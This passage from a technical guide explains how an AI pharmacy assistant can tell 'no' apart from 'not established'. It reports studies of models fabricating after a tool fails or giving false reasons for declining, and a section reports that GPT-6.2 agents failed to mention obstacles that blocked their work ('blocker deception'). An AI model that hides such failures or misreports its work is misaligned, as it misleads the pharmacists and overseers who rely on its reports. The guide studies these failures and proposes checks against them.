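More thorough answers can contain more errors even when the error rate stays the same. Fan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the legal questions at several levels of reasoning effort and sampled up to five claims from each of 300 answers. Between low and high effort, the number of sampled claims rose from 1,184 to 1,454, while the share that were hallucinated fell from 46.2 to 44.8 per cent. The average number of hallucinated claims sampled per answer still rose, from about 1.8 to 2.2.

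Some evidence suggests that narrower requests also make each answer more reliable. Hallucination became less common with each turn in the coding conversations but more common in the domains that required citations. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to users' requests shrinking from "build X" to "fix this function". By the later turns the model also had working code in its context, so smaller requests may not fully explain the fall. In a separate experiment with short factual questions, models declined to answer far more often than they had when writing at length.

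Even short answers are often wrong when the error rate per claim is high. If a third of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with five claims has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with two has a 56 per cent chance. Short answers can also mislead by omission. "Yes, moderate" may accurately report the handbook's entry but leave out that the interaction matters only for patients with kidney disease. Counting false claims will not detect such omissions, so the developer has to decide which qualifications an answer must always include.

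### Sending other questions elsewhere

Pharmacists will ask other questions, however well the developer closes the handbook question. The system therefore needs to check whether a question belongs to the closed task before the model answers. A database query can answer questions about the formulary without a language model. Requests for published studies can go to a librarian or to a search tool that lists papers without summarising them.

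Leaving this decision to the model is risky because it may not decline the questions it cannot answer. Fan and colleagues tested this with questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to decline when the item was invented, and had more trouble with the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that obscure items appear in the training data just often enough to prompt a guess. A real drug with few studies would count as an obscure item.

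Joren and colleagues built a separate filter that combines a judgement of whether the context is sufficient with the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right. The filter withholds answers that score below a threshold, which the developer sets to balance how many questions are answered against how accurate the answers are. In the best case, adding the sufficiency judgement raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points over using the model's confidence alone. It did not help Gemma 27B on Musique, where the model was initially right only 18.4 per cent of the time.

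Questions based on a false premise are hard for any such filter because they look answerable. Before their main study, Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI a question based on the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. The tool did not correct the mistake and added further false information about the case.

Routing leaves more work for people, and a system that declines often is not necessarily reliable when it does answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses, meaning refusals or answers without proper support, to more than 60 per cent of the questions. It hallucinated on about 17 per cent, which is more than two in five of the questions it answered completely. Lexis+ AI hallucinated about as often overall but answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately, so about one in five of its complete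 answers were hallucinations.

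## Writing a rule for what "not found" means

Some searches will find nothing, however well a developer narrows the task, and the system still has to give the user an answer. Unless the developer has specified that answer, the model has to improvise one. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, audited the prompts that come with nine frameworks for building AI agents. None included instructions for a tool call that fails or returns nothing usable.

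An explicit rule for what "not found" means is called a negation-as-failure policy, after the inference rule Clark described. The two basic policies are the denial rule, under which the system reports "not found" as "no", and the withholding rule, under which it reports "not established" and asserts nothing either way.

### Denying or withholding

The withholding rule limits fabrication on any task, however open. A system that follows it answers "yes" only when it has found an entry that states the claim, and "no" only when it has found one that states the opposite. The system can still misread an entry or repeat an error in the source, but it doesn't invent an answer when its material has gaps.

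The reply "not established" contains one claim, that the system searched a particular source and found nothing. The search software should supply the source's name and the time of the search, because a model could make those up too.

Withholding an answer whenever nothing is found makes a system less useful. A formulary has no entries for the drugs it leaves out, so an assistant that always withheld could never tell a pharmacist that a drug isn't on the list. The denial rule lets the assistant answer "no", and it is sound when a true completeness statement covers the claim, because the list then includes every true claim of that kind.

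If the completeness statement is untrue, the system produces false denials that look exactly like correct ones. Suppose that a share π of the claims people ask about are true, and that the record contains a share r of the true ones and no false ones. The share of "no" answers that are wrong is then

π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + 1 − π)

The allergy list at the Madrid hospital described earlier showed nothing for 41 of 223 patients with a drug allergy on record somewhere, so r was about 0.82. About 18 per cent of patients with a known drug allergy would therefore get a false "no". If one patient in ten has such an allergy, only about 2 per cent of all "no" answers would be wrong, and someone who checked a sample of answers might find that error rate acceptable.

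### Drafting a completeness statement

Before using the denial rule, a developer should write a completeness statement that justifies it. A usable statement names the kind of fact, the scope, the date, the person or body that vouches for it, and what would revoke it. Here is how the hospital might fill in these parts for its formulary and for the handbook of drug interactions.

| Part | Formulary | Handbook |
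|---|---|---|
| Kind of fact | Drugs that the committee has put on the list | Interactions that the editors have listed |
| Scope | The main hospital, all wards | Pairs in which both drugs have an entry |
| Date | This morning's copy | The current edition |
| Who vouches for it | The formulary pharmacist | The publisher |
| What would revoke it | A later committee decision or a failed update | A new edition or a published correction |

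The scope matters because the handbook lists no interactions for a drug that came on the market after the handbook went to press, however dangerous the drug is. The date matters because a correct "no" can become wrong. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Leonardo DiCaprio, who won his first Oscar in 2016. A system using an older list of winners would still say he has none.

Someone has to vouch that the list is complete, because its entries do not show this. Darari, Razniewski and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment*, compared two entries in Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. The entry for Apollo 11 named all three crew members, while the one for the film *Reservoir Dogs* left out one actor. Nothing in the data showed which list was complete.

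A question that draws on several lists needs a completeness statement for each. Darari and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional mission, Apollo 99, whose data list two crew members, Tony and Ted, and one child, Tony's son Toby. A query for the crew and their children returns only Tony and Toby. That answer would be incomplete if an unlisted crew member had a child, if Tony had another child, or if Ted had one. To rule out all three, the database needs statements that the crew list is complete, that all of Tony's children are listed, and that all of Ted's are. Only the last statement supports the conclusion that Ted has no children.

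A pharmacist's question can combine lists in the same way. The answer to "Does this drug interact with anything the patient takes?" depends on both the handbook and the patient's medication list. Even if the handbook is perfect, a "no" is unreliable if the patient takes something that is missing from the medication list.

### The procedure

The following pseudocode combines the two rules. It withholds by default and denies only where somebody has declared the source complete.

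```
answer(claim, source):
    search the source for the claim
    if the search failed or stopped early:          return "could not check"
    if a name in the claim matched no known name:   return "could not check"
    if entries both support and contradict it:      return "records conflict"
    if an entry supports it:                        return "yes"
    if an entry contradicts it:                     return "no"
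    if a valid completeness statement covers it:    return "no"
    otherwise:                                      return "not established"
```

The program checks the status of the search before reading the results. A search that timed out or returned only the first page of results has stopped early. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) supports checking the status first because it traces fabrication after a tool fault to the moment an agent first accepts the faulty data, before it retries anything.

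The check on names catches misspellings and synonyms. If a pharmacist types "Tylenol" and the formulary lists "acetaminophen", a plain text search finds nothing. HL7's health-record standard, FHIR, allows a server to return an ordinary empty result when it doesn't recognise a code, so a mistyped code can look like an absent drug. The program should therefore check names against a general drug dictionary that includes brand names and synonyms, not against the formulary. If it used the formulary for this check, it would treat every unlisted drug as an unknown name and could never answer "no".

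Next the program looks for entries that affirm or deny the claim. Few databases contain many explicit denials. In Wikidata, which has more than 100 million items, Razniewski and colleagues counted about 20,600 statements that record the absence of any value, such as that Angela Merkel has no children. So for most absent facts, a system can answer "no" only with the help of a completeness statement.

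If one record lists a penicillin allergy and another lists "none known", the assistant should show both. The conflict also suggests that the "none known" entry is out of date, so the hospital should not rely on it until someone has asked the patient.

### Failed searches, empty results and recorded denials

A pharmacist needs to do something different in each of these cases. If the search failed, the pharmacist has to try again or call another department. If the allergy list is blank, someone has to ask the patient. If a clinician has recorded that the patient has no known allergies, the pharmacist can go ahead after the usual confirmation. If an assistant replied "no allergies found" in all three cases, the pharmacist wouldn't know which step to take.

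Health-data standards distinguish between a search that couldn't be run and one that found nothing. Canada Health Infoway's *HTTP Status Codes* requires a server to return an error code when it cannot run a search, and treats this separately from a search with no matches. In HL7's *Example OperationOutcome/searchfail (JSON)*, a server reports that it can't search for an exact name. If it had returned an empty list instead, a program might have concluded that no such patient existed. Health NZ's *FHIR New Zealand Patient Summary IG* (2024), a draft standard, adds a code for cases where the source system is unavailable, with a warning that information about the patient may exist but be missing from the summary.

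These signals also affect what a language model does. Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 questions about data in fictional internal systems, such as a bank account balance, and had the tool always return something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value without a warning, or gave a false reason for declining. With a typical operator's prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest responses when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45.3 per cent of responses were dishonest. The model is now old, but a clear error code is easy to add.

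Sethi and colleagues count it as fabrication when a model reads missing data as zero or "none". They are right about a bank balance, because every account has one. But for a formulary, an empty result does justify a "no". A model that sees only "no rows returned" can't tell which case it is in, so the tool should send any statement about the data's completeness along with its results.

### What the pharmacy assistant should reply

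The hospital can write the replies in advance and let software fill in the parts in square brackets.

| Question | What the assistant found | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Is this drug on the formulary? | No entry in a complete, current list | "No. [Drug] is not on the formulary dated [date]. The hospital may still be able to obtain it." |
| (b) Is this patient allergic to penicillin? | A valid entry of "no known drug allergies" | "No known penicillin allergy. [Clinician] recorded 'no known drug allergies' on [date]. Confirm with the patient." |
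| (b) Is this patient allergic to penicillin? | A blank list with no reason given | "Not established. The allergy list in [system] is blank. Ask the patient." |
| (c) Has any published study reported an interaction? | No matching study | "Not established. A search of [database] on [date] for [drug names] found no such study. Others may exist." |
| Any of these | An error or an unfinished search | "Could not check. The search of [source] failed at [time]. This is not a 'no'." |

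For question (b), the word "known" limits the claim to what the clinician's entry supports. An assistant that shortened the reply to "no penicillin allergy" would make a claim about the patient's body that the entry doesn't support.

The reply to question (c) begins with "not established" because a pharmacist in a hurry could take "found no such study" to mean the drugs are safe together. If the pharmacist asks whether the handbook lists an interaction, the assistant can give a firmer answer: "No. The [edition] handbook covers both drugs and lists no interaction between them."

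Fixed wording stops the model from softening "not established" into "there don't appear to be any", though it sounds stiff and won't cover every follow-up question.

### How health records code an absence

HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance* distinguishes among a record stating that a patient has no known allergies, one that omits allergies, and one in which nobody has reviewed them. A report on a single visit might omit allergies because they weren't relevant. A program that treated every omission as "no" would then record, without evidence, that the patient had no known allergies.

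HL7 prefers clinicians to record "no known allergy" as its own entry rather than leave the allergy list empty and attach a reason. The entry has a code from SNOMED CT, a widely used dictionary of clinical terms. A program that searches the allergy records then finds it in the same place as the allergies.

The entry also has most of the parts of a completeness statement. Its code gives the kind of fact, and other fields identify the patient, the date and the person who made the assertion. A status field shows whether the statement still holds.

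One of HL7's sample allergy lists is for an invented patient called Peter Chalmers. It has two entries, "no known food allergies" and an allergy to penicillin. From that list, an assistant can answer that he has no known peanut allergy and that he is allergic to penicillin. Neither entry covers latex, so if a nurse asks about it, the answer is "not established".

A new entry can cancel an earlier statement that a patient has no known allergies. If a clinician adds an intolerance to grape flavour, HL7 advises removing "no known food allergies" from the list. The old entry also needs the status "refuted", so that other systems stop treating it as current. On an ordinary entry such as "penicillin allergy", "refuted" means that testing or a similar check has ruled the allergy out, but on a "no known allergy" entry it means that the patient does have a known allergy. A program that matched the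 words "no known allergy" and ignored the status would report no allergy just after somebody had discovered one.

Counting entries isn't enough either, because a list with one entry may record an allergy, a denial of any allergies, or a lack of information. An example in the *LK NEHR Sri Lanka Patient Summary (IPS based) Implementation Guide* has an allergy entry coded "no information about allergies".

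HL7 (2026) defines six reasons a list can be empty, and only one, "nil known", supports saying that no such items exist. The other five are that nobody asked, the information is unavailable, someone withheld the contents for privacy, work on the list has not begun, or the list has closed.

This coding helps only if the assistant reads the part of the record where staff have used it. In the hospital audit *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan*, staff recorded both allergies and "none known" mostly on the drug charts rather than in the clinical notes. An assistant that read only the notes would often have to withhold an answer that was on the chart.

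### Open reasoning and closed checking on the web

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has a format called RDF for publishing facts as short statements such as "Apollo 11, crew member, Neil Armstrong". RDF data are open by default, as Darari and colleagues note. The consortium also publishes two languages that treat gaps in such data differently. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), which is used to draw conclusions, keeps the open-world assumption. The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), which is used to check whether data have the required form, treats the data as if they were complete.

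Suppose a hospital writes a rule in both OWL and SHACL that every patient has a date of birth, and one patient's record lacks it. An OWL reasoner infers that the patient has a date of birth that isn't in the data, so it reports no error, while a SHACL checker reports one.

OWL and SHACL also treat names differently. Suppose each patient may have at most one family doctor, but one record lists both Dr Lee and Dr Li. OWL doesn't assume that different names belong to different people, so a reasoner infers that Lee and Li are the same person, unless the data specify that they are different people. A SHACL checker counts two doctors and reports an error.

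Both results are correct, because OWL draws conclusions about the patient while SHACL tests the record. A developer can use this distinction to replace an open question such as "Does this patient have an allergy?", which may have no answer in the data, with "Does this record contain an allergy entry?", which always has one. A system that has searched the whole record can safely say there is no entry, as long as it makes clear that it is describing the record.

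### Pairing a language model with a logic program

A developer can also write the policy as a logic program and have other software run it. Answer set programming suits this because it has two kinds of negation: `not p` means the program cannot derive p, while `-p` means p is false. In the following program for the handbook, a, b and c are drugs and `:-` means "if".

```
1.  interacts(a, b).
2.  covered(a).  covered(b).  covered(c).
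3.  interacts(X, Y) :- interacts(Y, X).
4.  -interacts(X, Y) :- covered(X), covered(Y), not interacts(X, Y).
```

Line 4 is the denial rule, and its two "covered" conditions limit it to drugs that have an entry in the handbook. When a pharmacist asks about a and c, the program cannot derive an interaction, finds that the handbook covers both drugs, and concludes that the handbook lists none. A new drug, d, has no entry, so the program can derive neither `interacts(a, d)` nor `-interacts(a, d)`, and the system should reply "not established". Line 3 is easy to forget, but without it the program would deny an interaction between b and a, even though line 1 records one between a and b.

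Answer set programming also handles the doctor's note that an infection is "viral or bacterial", which produced a contradiction under Reiter's closure. The program returns two answer sets, or alternative collections of conclusions, one containing the viral infection and the other the bacterial one. A cautious system asserts only the conclusions that appear in both.

Such programs need input in a strict logical form, so researchers had rarely used them on ordinary text, according to Yang, Ishay and Lee's *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023). In their system, a language model translates the text into logical statements, and a solver called CLINGO works out what follows from them. They tested it on sets of reasoning puzzles, including bAbI, which asks questions about very short stories.

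Reasoning about a story requires a rule for what the story doesn't mention. Yang and colleagues cite the commonsense law of inertia, under which a fact stays true until some action changes it. If a story puts Mary in the kitchen and never mentions her leaving, she is still there. But if the story says she goes to the garden and the language model omits that sentence from its translation, the solver will still put her in the kitchen, with no sign of uncertainty, because it reasons exactly from the translation and can't detect what is missing.

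The handbook program has the same weakness. If the language model adds `covered(d)` by mistake, line 4 turns "not established" into a false "no". The developer should therefore load the list of covered drugs directly from the handbook and let the model translate only the pharmacist's question. This matters more as researchers give language models more of the work. *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (2025) applies the pairing to medicine. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) has language models supply the logical theories, and a model that writes the rules could also write an unjustified denial rule.

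*Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) tested how well language models apply such rules without a solver, using three tasks: deciding whether a statement follows from a program, checking a proposed answer set, and computing answer sets from scratch. The models' performance depended heavily on features of the program, including how many answer sets it had and whether it used `not`, which any policy for "not found" needs. Newer models may be more consistent, but a solver already applies the four lines above exactly, so there is little reason to use a model instead.

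## Whether models obey the rule

If a language model writes the replies, a rule for "not found" works only when the model follows it. The pharmacy assistant could have clear instructions to withhold unsupported answers and still tell a pharmacist, without evidence, that two drugs are safe together. In recent experiments, instructions made models abstain more often, but not as often as the instructions called for.

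### Stating the cost of an error

One way to tell a model when to abstain is to put a price on errors. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − L(1 − p)

by answering. This beats the zero points for abstaining exactly when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold t. If there is no penalty for errors, t is zero and the model should always guess. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points give thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 per cent.

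Kalai and colleagues tested whether models adjust to a threshold when the prompt states how answers are scored. In February 2026 they gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. (The instructions that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 where the paper names GPT-5.) The prompts expressed each penalty as partial credit for abstaining. With 75 per cent credit for "I don't know", a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right, as with a penalty of 3.

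Kalai and colleagues found that, with one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. The models still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

A negative score shows how reliable the answers were. If a model gives c right answers and w wrong ones, its score is negative when c is less than L × w, which is the same as

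c/(c + w) < L/(1 + L)

At a penalty of 3, fewer than 75 per cent of the answers each model chose to give were right, and at a penalty of 9, fewer than 90 per cent were. The models may have tried to follow the scoring but overestimated their chances, or they may have partly ignored it. The same models might reach these percentages on easier questions.

### Asking the model twice

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple check that runs outside the model. A program sends the model the same question twice, then shows it both answers and has it judge whether they agree. The program returns the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't. The check works because the model tends to change its answer between attempts when it is guessing, but not when it remembers the fact.

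The table shows the effect when the prompt contained only the question. The shares of wrong answers come from the difference between the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1, so they are approximate.

| Share of all questions | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
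| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed a third of Claude's wrong answers and about two thirds of the other models'. It cannot catch a wrong answer that a model gives twice, which tends to happen when the model has learned a wrong fact.

The scores at a penalty of 1 allow a comparison between stating the penalty and running the check. A perfect score is 1.

| Score at a penalty of 1 | Neither | Penalty stated | Check | Both |
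|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check had a larger effect than stating the penalty did for Gemini and GPT-5, and about the same effect for the other two models. It takes more work, because every question needs a second answer and a comparison, whereas stating the penalty takes one sentence.

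### Questions that nobody could answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, but an empty search is more like a question that can't be answered from the available information. For example, a dog owner might ask how much prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but not mention the dog's weight.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, drawn from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked a necessary detail, some rested on a false premise, and others had no known answer. The researchers measured how often the models abstained, using a lenient standard under which a caveat or a partial answer could count as abstention.

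Results varied widely between datasets. Models were almost perfect at abstaining on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but they almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) abstained about equally often.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24 per cent on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, which such training targets. The researchers had made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and then gave an answer based on it.

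Models also gave definite answers after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers. If that is right, some of these errors occur even though the model has detected that the question is unanswerable, so better detection would not remove them.

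Kirichenko and colleagues studied how training affects abstention using Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Training on example answers and on people's preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions that lacked a necessary detail. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, reduced abstention. This fits the argument that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, though the evidence comes from one family of models.

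All the models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 or 2025, and the program that classified responses as abstentions or not was right 88 per cent of the time. The effect of reasoning is probably not universal, since more reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HalluWorld's undecidable questions.

Ordinary and reasoning models also abstained more when Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing the situations in which a model should not answer, and needless abstention increased little. The researchers doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying problem.

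### Making a gap visible

A model can follow a rule about missing information only if it notices that something is missing. In Fu and colleagues' AbsenceBench test, models had to find deleted lines by comparing two versions of a text, and they often missed them. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average score, 71.2 per cent. No model scored above 40 per cent on lists of changes to computer code. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that they may struggle to spot one absent entry in a long record.

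The researchers suspected that the models' attention mechanism, which lets a network draw on earlier parts of a text, has nothing to attend to where a line is missing. To test this, they marked each place where they had deleted a line, and scores rose by 35.7 per cent on average. Reasoning raised scores by only 7.9 per cent and used about 8,000 extra tokens (chunks of text) per task, which is longer than the average input.

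These are old models, but marking gaps takes almost no effort. When the pharmacy assistant's software passes a patient summary to the model, the software should write "allergy list: blank, no reason recorded" instead of leaving out the allergy section.

### Requests for things that do not exist

Programming offers a cleaner test, because researchers can write requests that are impossible to fulfil. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 270 such requests to 17 open-weight models. Many were for a package (ready-made software) that nobody has published. Others were for something mathematically impossible, such as compression that shrinks every file.

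They counted a response as a hallucination if its code relied on something that does not exist or claimed to do something impossible, even if the response included a warning. By that definition, the models hallucinated on 54 per cent of the requests and refused 31 per cent. For the other 15 per cent, they gave a sensible answer, for instance by correcting a misspelled package name.

Confident fabrication, meaning complete code with no caveat, was the most common failure for every model and made up 66 per cent of all hallucinations. In another 19 per cent, the model warned that the request might be impossible and then wrote the code anyway. These shares are rough because the automatic judge matched human labels for the type of failure only 67 per cent of the time. It was much better at recognising hallucinations.

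One request was for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real.

Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibility, but only somewhat better at recognising invented names.

| Hallucination rate | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
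|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible names of things that do not exist | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

A likely reason is that textbooks and web pages often explain the famous impossibility results, but no text lists the names that nobody has used. To conclude from memory that a package does not exist, a model would have to rely on never having seen its name. This inference, called negation as failure, would often be wrong about obscure packages because the model's memory is incomplete. The official registry lists every package it publishes, so a program that looks up the name there can correctly report that no such package exists.

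The models were most cautious when a request looked odd. They accepted 14 per cent of misspelled package names but 94 per cent of correctly spelled, fictional JavaScript ones. They hallucinated on 64 per cent of requests that mentioned internal documentation and 43 per cent of those from someone who claimed to be learning the language. Each request had only one phrasing, so other differences between requests may have contributed. Still, a model that is most cautious when requests look odd is poorly suited to a hospital, where nearly every question looks routine.

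All 17 models in the study have downloadable weights, and the strongest closed models may do better. Even among these 17, results ranged from 90 per cent for CodeLlama 7B, released in 2023, to 23 per cent for MiniMax-M3, released in 2026.

### Obstacles that the model does not mention

An agent working on a task with several steps can also hit an obstacle and carry on without mentioning it in its report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI treats this as a form of deception, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

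The rule from the previous section requires the reply "could not check" whenever a search fails. If a hospital relies on the model to report the failure, an upgrade could make those reports less reliable, even if the new model is better at most other things. The search software already detects failed searches, so it can send the reply directly to the pharmacist.

### Prompts, training and outside checks

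Putting the rule in a prompt is the easiest way to enforce it, and all the evidence above suggests that it helps. The instruction to leave missing values blank helped in the web-page test too. But a prompt only changes how often the model breaks the rule, so any single reply may still break it. The size of the change depends on the model and on how the user phrases the question.

Training can change behaviour more deeply than instructions can. GPT-5-mini, for example, declines most SimpleQA questions without being told to. But training doesn't guarantee how a model will behave in a particular reply either, and a later stage can undo the effect of an earlier one, as happened with Tülu 3. Most hospitals also buy a model that someone else trained, and the supplier may replace it.

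Code outside the model can guarantee that a condition is met if it can test the condition exactly and controls what the user sees. For the formulary, a program can look up the drug and choose the reply, so the model only has to turn the pharmacist's wording into a drug name. If the model gets the name right, its tendency to guess cannot affect the answer. For published studies, the program can withhold every "no", because no completeness statement covers the literature. It can also require each "yes" to include the record number of a paper the search returned, which rules out invented papers.

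These guarantees apply only to replies in a fixed form. If the model writes free text, the program has to classify a reply such as "nothing in the literature suggests a problem" as a "no". That usually requires another language model, which makes its own errors.

The outside check also cannot show whether a real paper reports the interaction. Dasu and colleagues measured how common this kind of error is in code. In 47 per cent of the hallucinations, the code tried to install or use something that does not exist, which a lookup can catch. In 43 per cent, the code used only real components but came with a false claim about what it did. Some of these came from requests for fictional packages, where the model wrote ordinary code and gave it the fictional name.

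A package can also pass a registry lookup and still be the wrong one. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended pywfm for reading oscilloscope files, but the package of that name is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. Attackers can also publish harmful software under a name that models often invent, and that name will then pass the lookup. The registry is still a complete list of what people have published, but being on it does not make a package safe or suitable.

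The opposite error is to block something real because the list has it under another name, as with win32com. The hospital therefore has to maintain the lists behind the check as carefully as the formulary.

As another check, Dasu and colleagues suggest blocking code whenever the model has expressed doubt about the request. This would target the 19 per cent of hallucinations that came with a warning, but not the confident ones.

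### The cost of needless abstention

Every method that makes a system abstain more will also suppress some right answers. Each one sends a pharmacist to look up something the assistant could have supplied. To compare methods, a developer can count the right answers lost and the wrong answers avoided. More abstention is worthwhile when

L × (wrong answers avoided) > right answers lost

where L is again the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one.

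When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, a cautious model, to always give its best guess, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2 to 1.5 per cent. Its right answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so most of the abstentions were justified. The table compares this with the effect of asking the other models twice.

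| Per 100 questions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Worthwhile if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's usual caution | 6 | 56 | 0.1 |
| Check on GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Check on Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Check on Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.4 |
| Check on Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.5 |

In a hospital, a wrong answer about a drug interaction does far more than half as much harm as a right answer does good, so all five would be worthwhile. But the check on Gemini withheld about one in seven of the answers Gemini would have got right. A developer who measured only accuracy would reject the check for all four models, because it lowered each model's accuracy when the prompt did not state the scoring.

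Caution has less benefit when the question is easy or the answer is in view, because there are fewer wrong answers to avoid. Dasu and colleagues tested for needless refusals with 91 programming requests that closely resembled the impossible ones but had a solution. The 17 models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses. Their low refusal rate on impossible requests was therefore not necessary to avoid needless refusals, and there seems to be room for much more caution.

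Some requests received neither an answer nor a refusal. MiniMax-M3, which hallucinated least, used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and gave no answer to 28 of 361 requests. Eight of those 28 were among the 91 requests that had a solution. With eight times the allowance, it finished 23 of the 28. A deployed system should report such a case as "could not check".

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input. A test with only unanswerable questions would give full marks to a system that never answers. *HalluLens* avoids this by pairing two kinds of question. One set covers facts from Wikipedia, which most models have seen in training, and a model should answer these. The other asks about things that do not exist, such as a made-up Hong Kong bookshop, and a model should decline to answer.

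The hospital's rule needs a third kind because it sometimes requires a firm "no", such as when a drug is missing from a complete and current formulary. "Not established" is the wrong reply in that case, and a general instruction to abstain when unsure makes that reply more likely. The pharmacist would then have to check by hand a list that the software had already searched in full.

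## Testing a deployment and stating a bound

Suppose the pharmacy assistant has done well in trials, and the hospital wants to tell its pharmacists that at most 1 per cent of the assistant's answers contain a fabrication. To support that claim, someone has to test the assistant on the kinds of questions it will get in use, count the answers that contain a fabrication, and work out from that count how high the true rate could be.

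### Choosing the questions

The best test questions are sampled from the log of real ones, with each logged question equally likely to be chosen. Hard questions are good for finding faults, but the failure rate on them is not the rate users will experience. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) tests for hallucinations on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and describes these conversations as "not a representative slice of all production traffic".

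OpenAI has also tried forecasting from random samples. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers repeated the count on live traffic after the release. Among the disallowed-content categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a test built from difficult prompts.

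The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted 1.7 cases of a behaviour called calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the test environment and the live product. The hospital should therefore test the whole assistant, including its search software and current lists, rather than the model alone. If the hospital has no log yet, it can run a pilot in which pharmacists check every answer.

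A random sample may contain few questions whose right answer is "none" or "not established". If these make up 5 per cent of use, a sample of 300 has about 15 of them. The developer can create more from real questions by altering a copy of the data, for instance by deleting a drug from the formulary, blanking an allergy list or making a search fail. The developer needs to report the results on these extra questions separately, since including them would distort the overall rate.

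The score sheet should also separate different kinds of error.

| Correct reply | Assistant's reply | Score as |
|---|---|---|
| Any | A "yes" or a detail that nothing supports | Invented fact |
| "Yes" or "not established" | "No" | Wrong denial |
| "Yes" or "no" | "Not established" | Needless withholding |
| "Could not check" | "Not established" | Unreported failure |

When the correct reply was "not established", a "no" counts as a wrong denial even if it happens to be true, because the assistant had no grounds for it. Invented facts and wrong denials do different harm. An invented penicillin allergy may deprive a patient of the best drug, while denying a real one may lead to the patient being given penicillin and going into shock. The two errors often need different remedies too, since a wrong denial may come from a gap in a list, which changing the model would not fix.

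### From no failures to an upper bound

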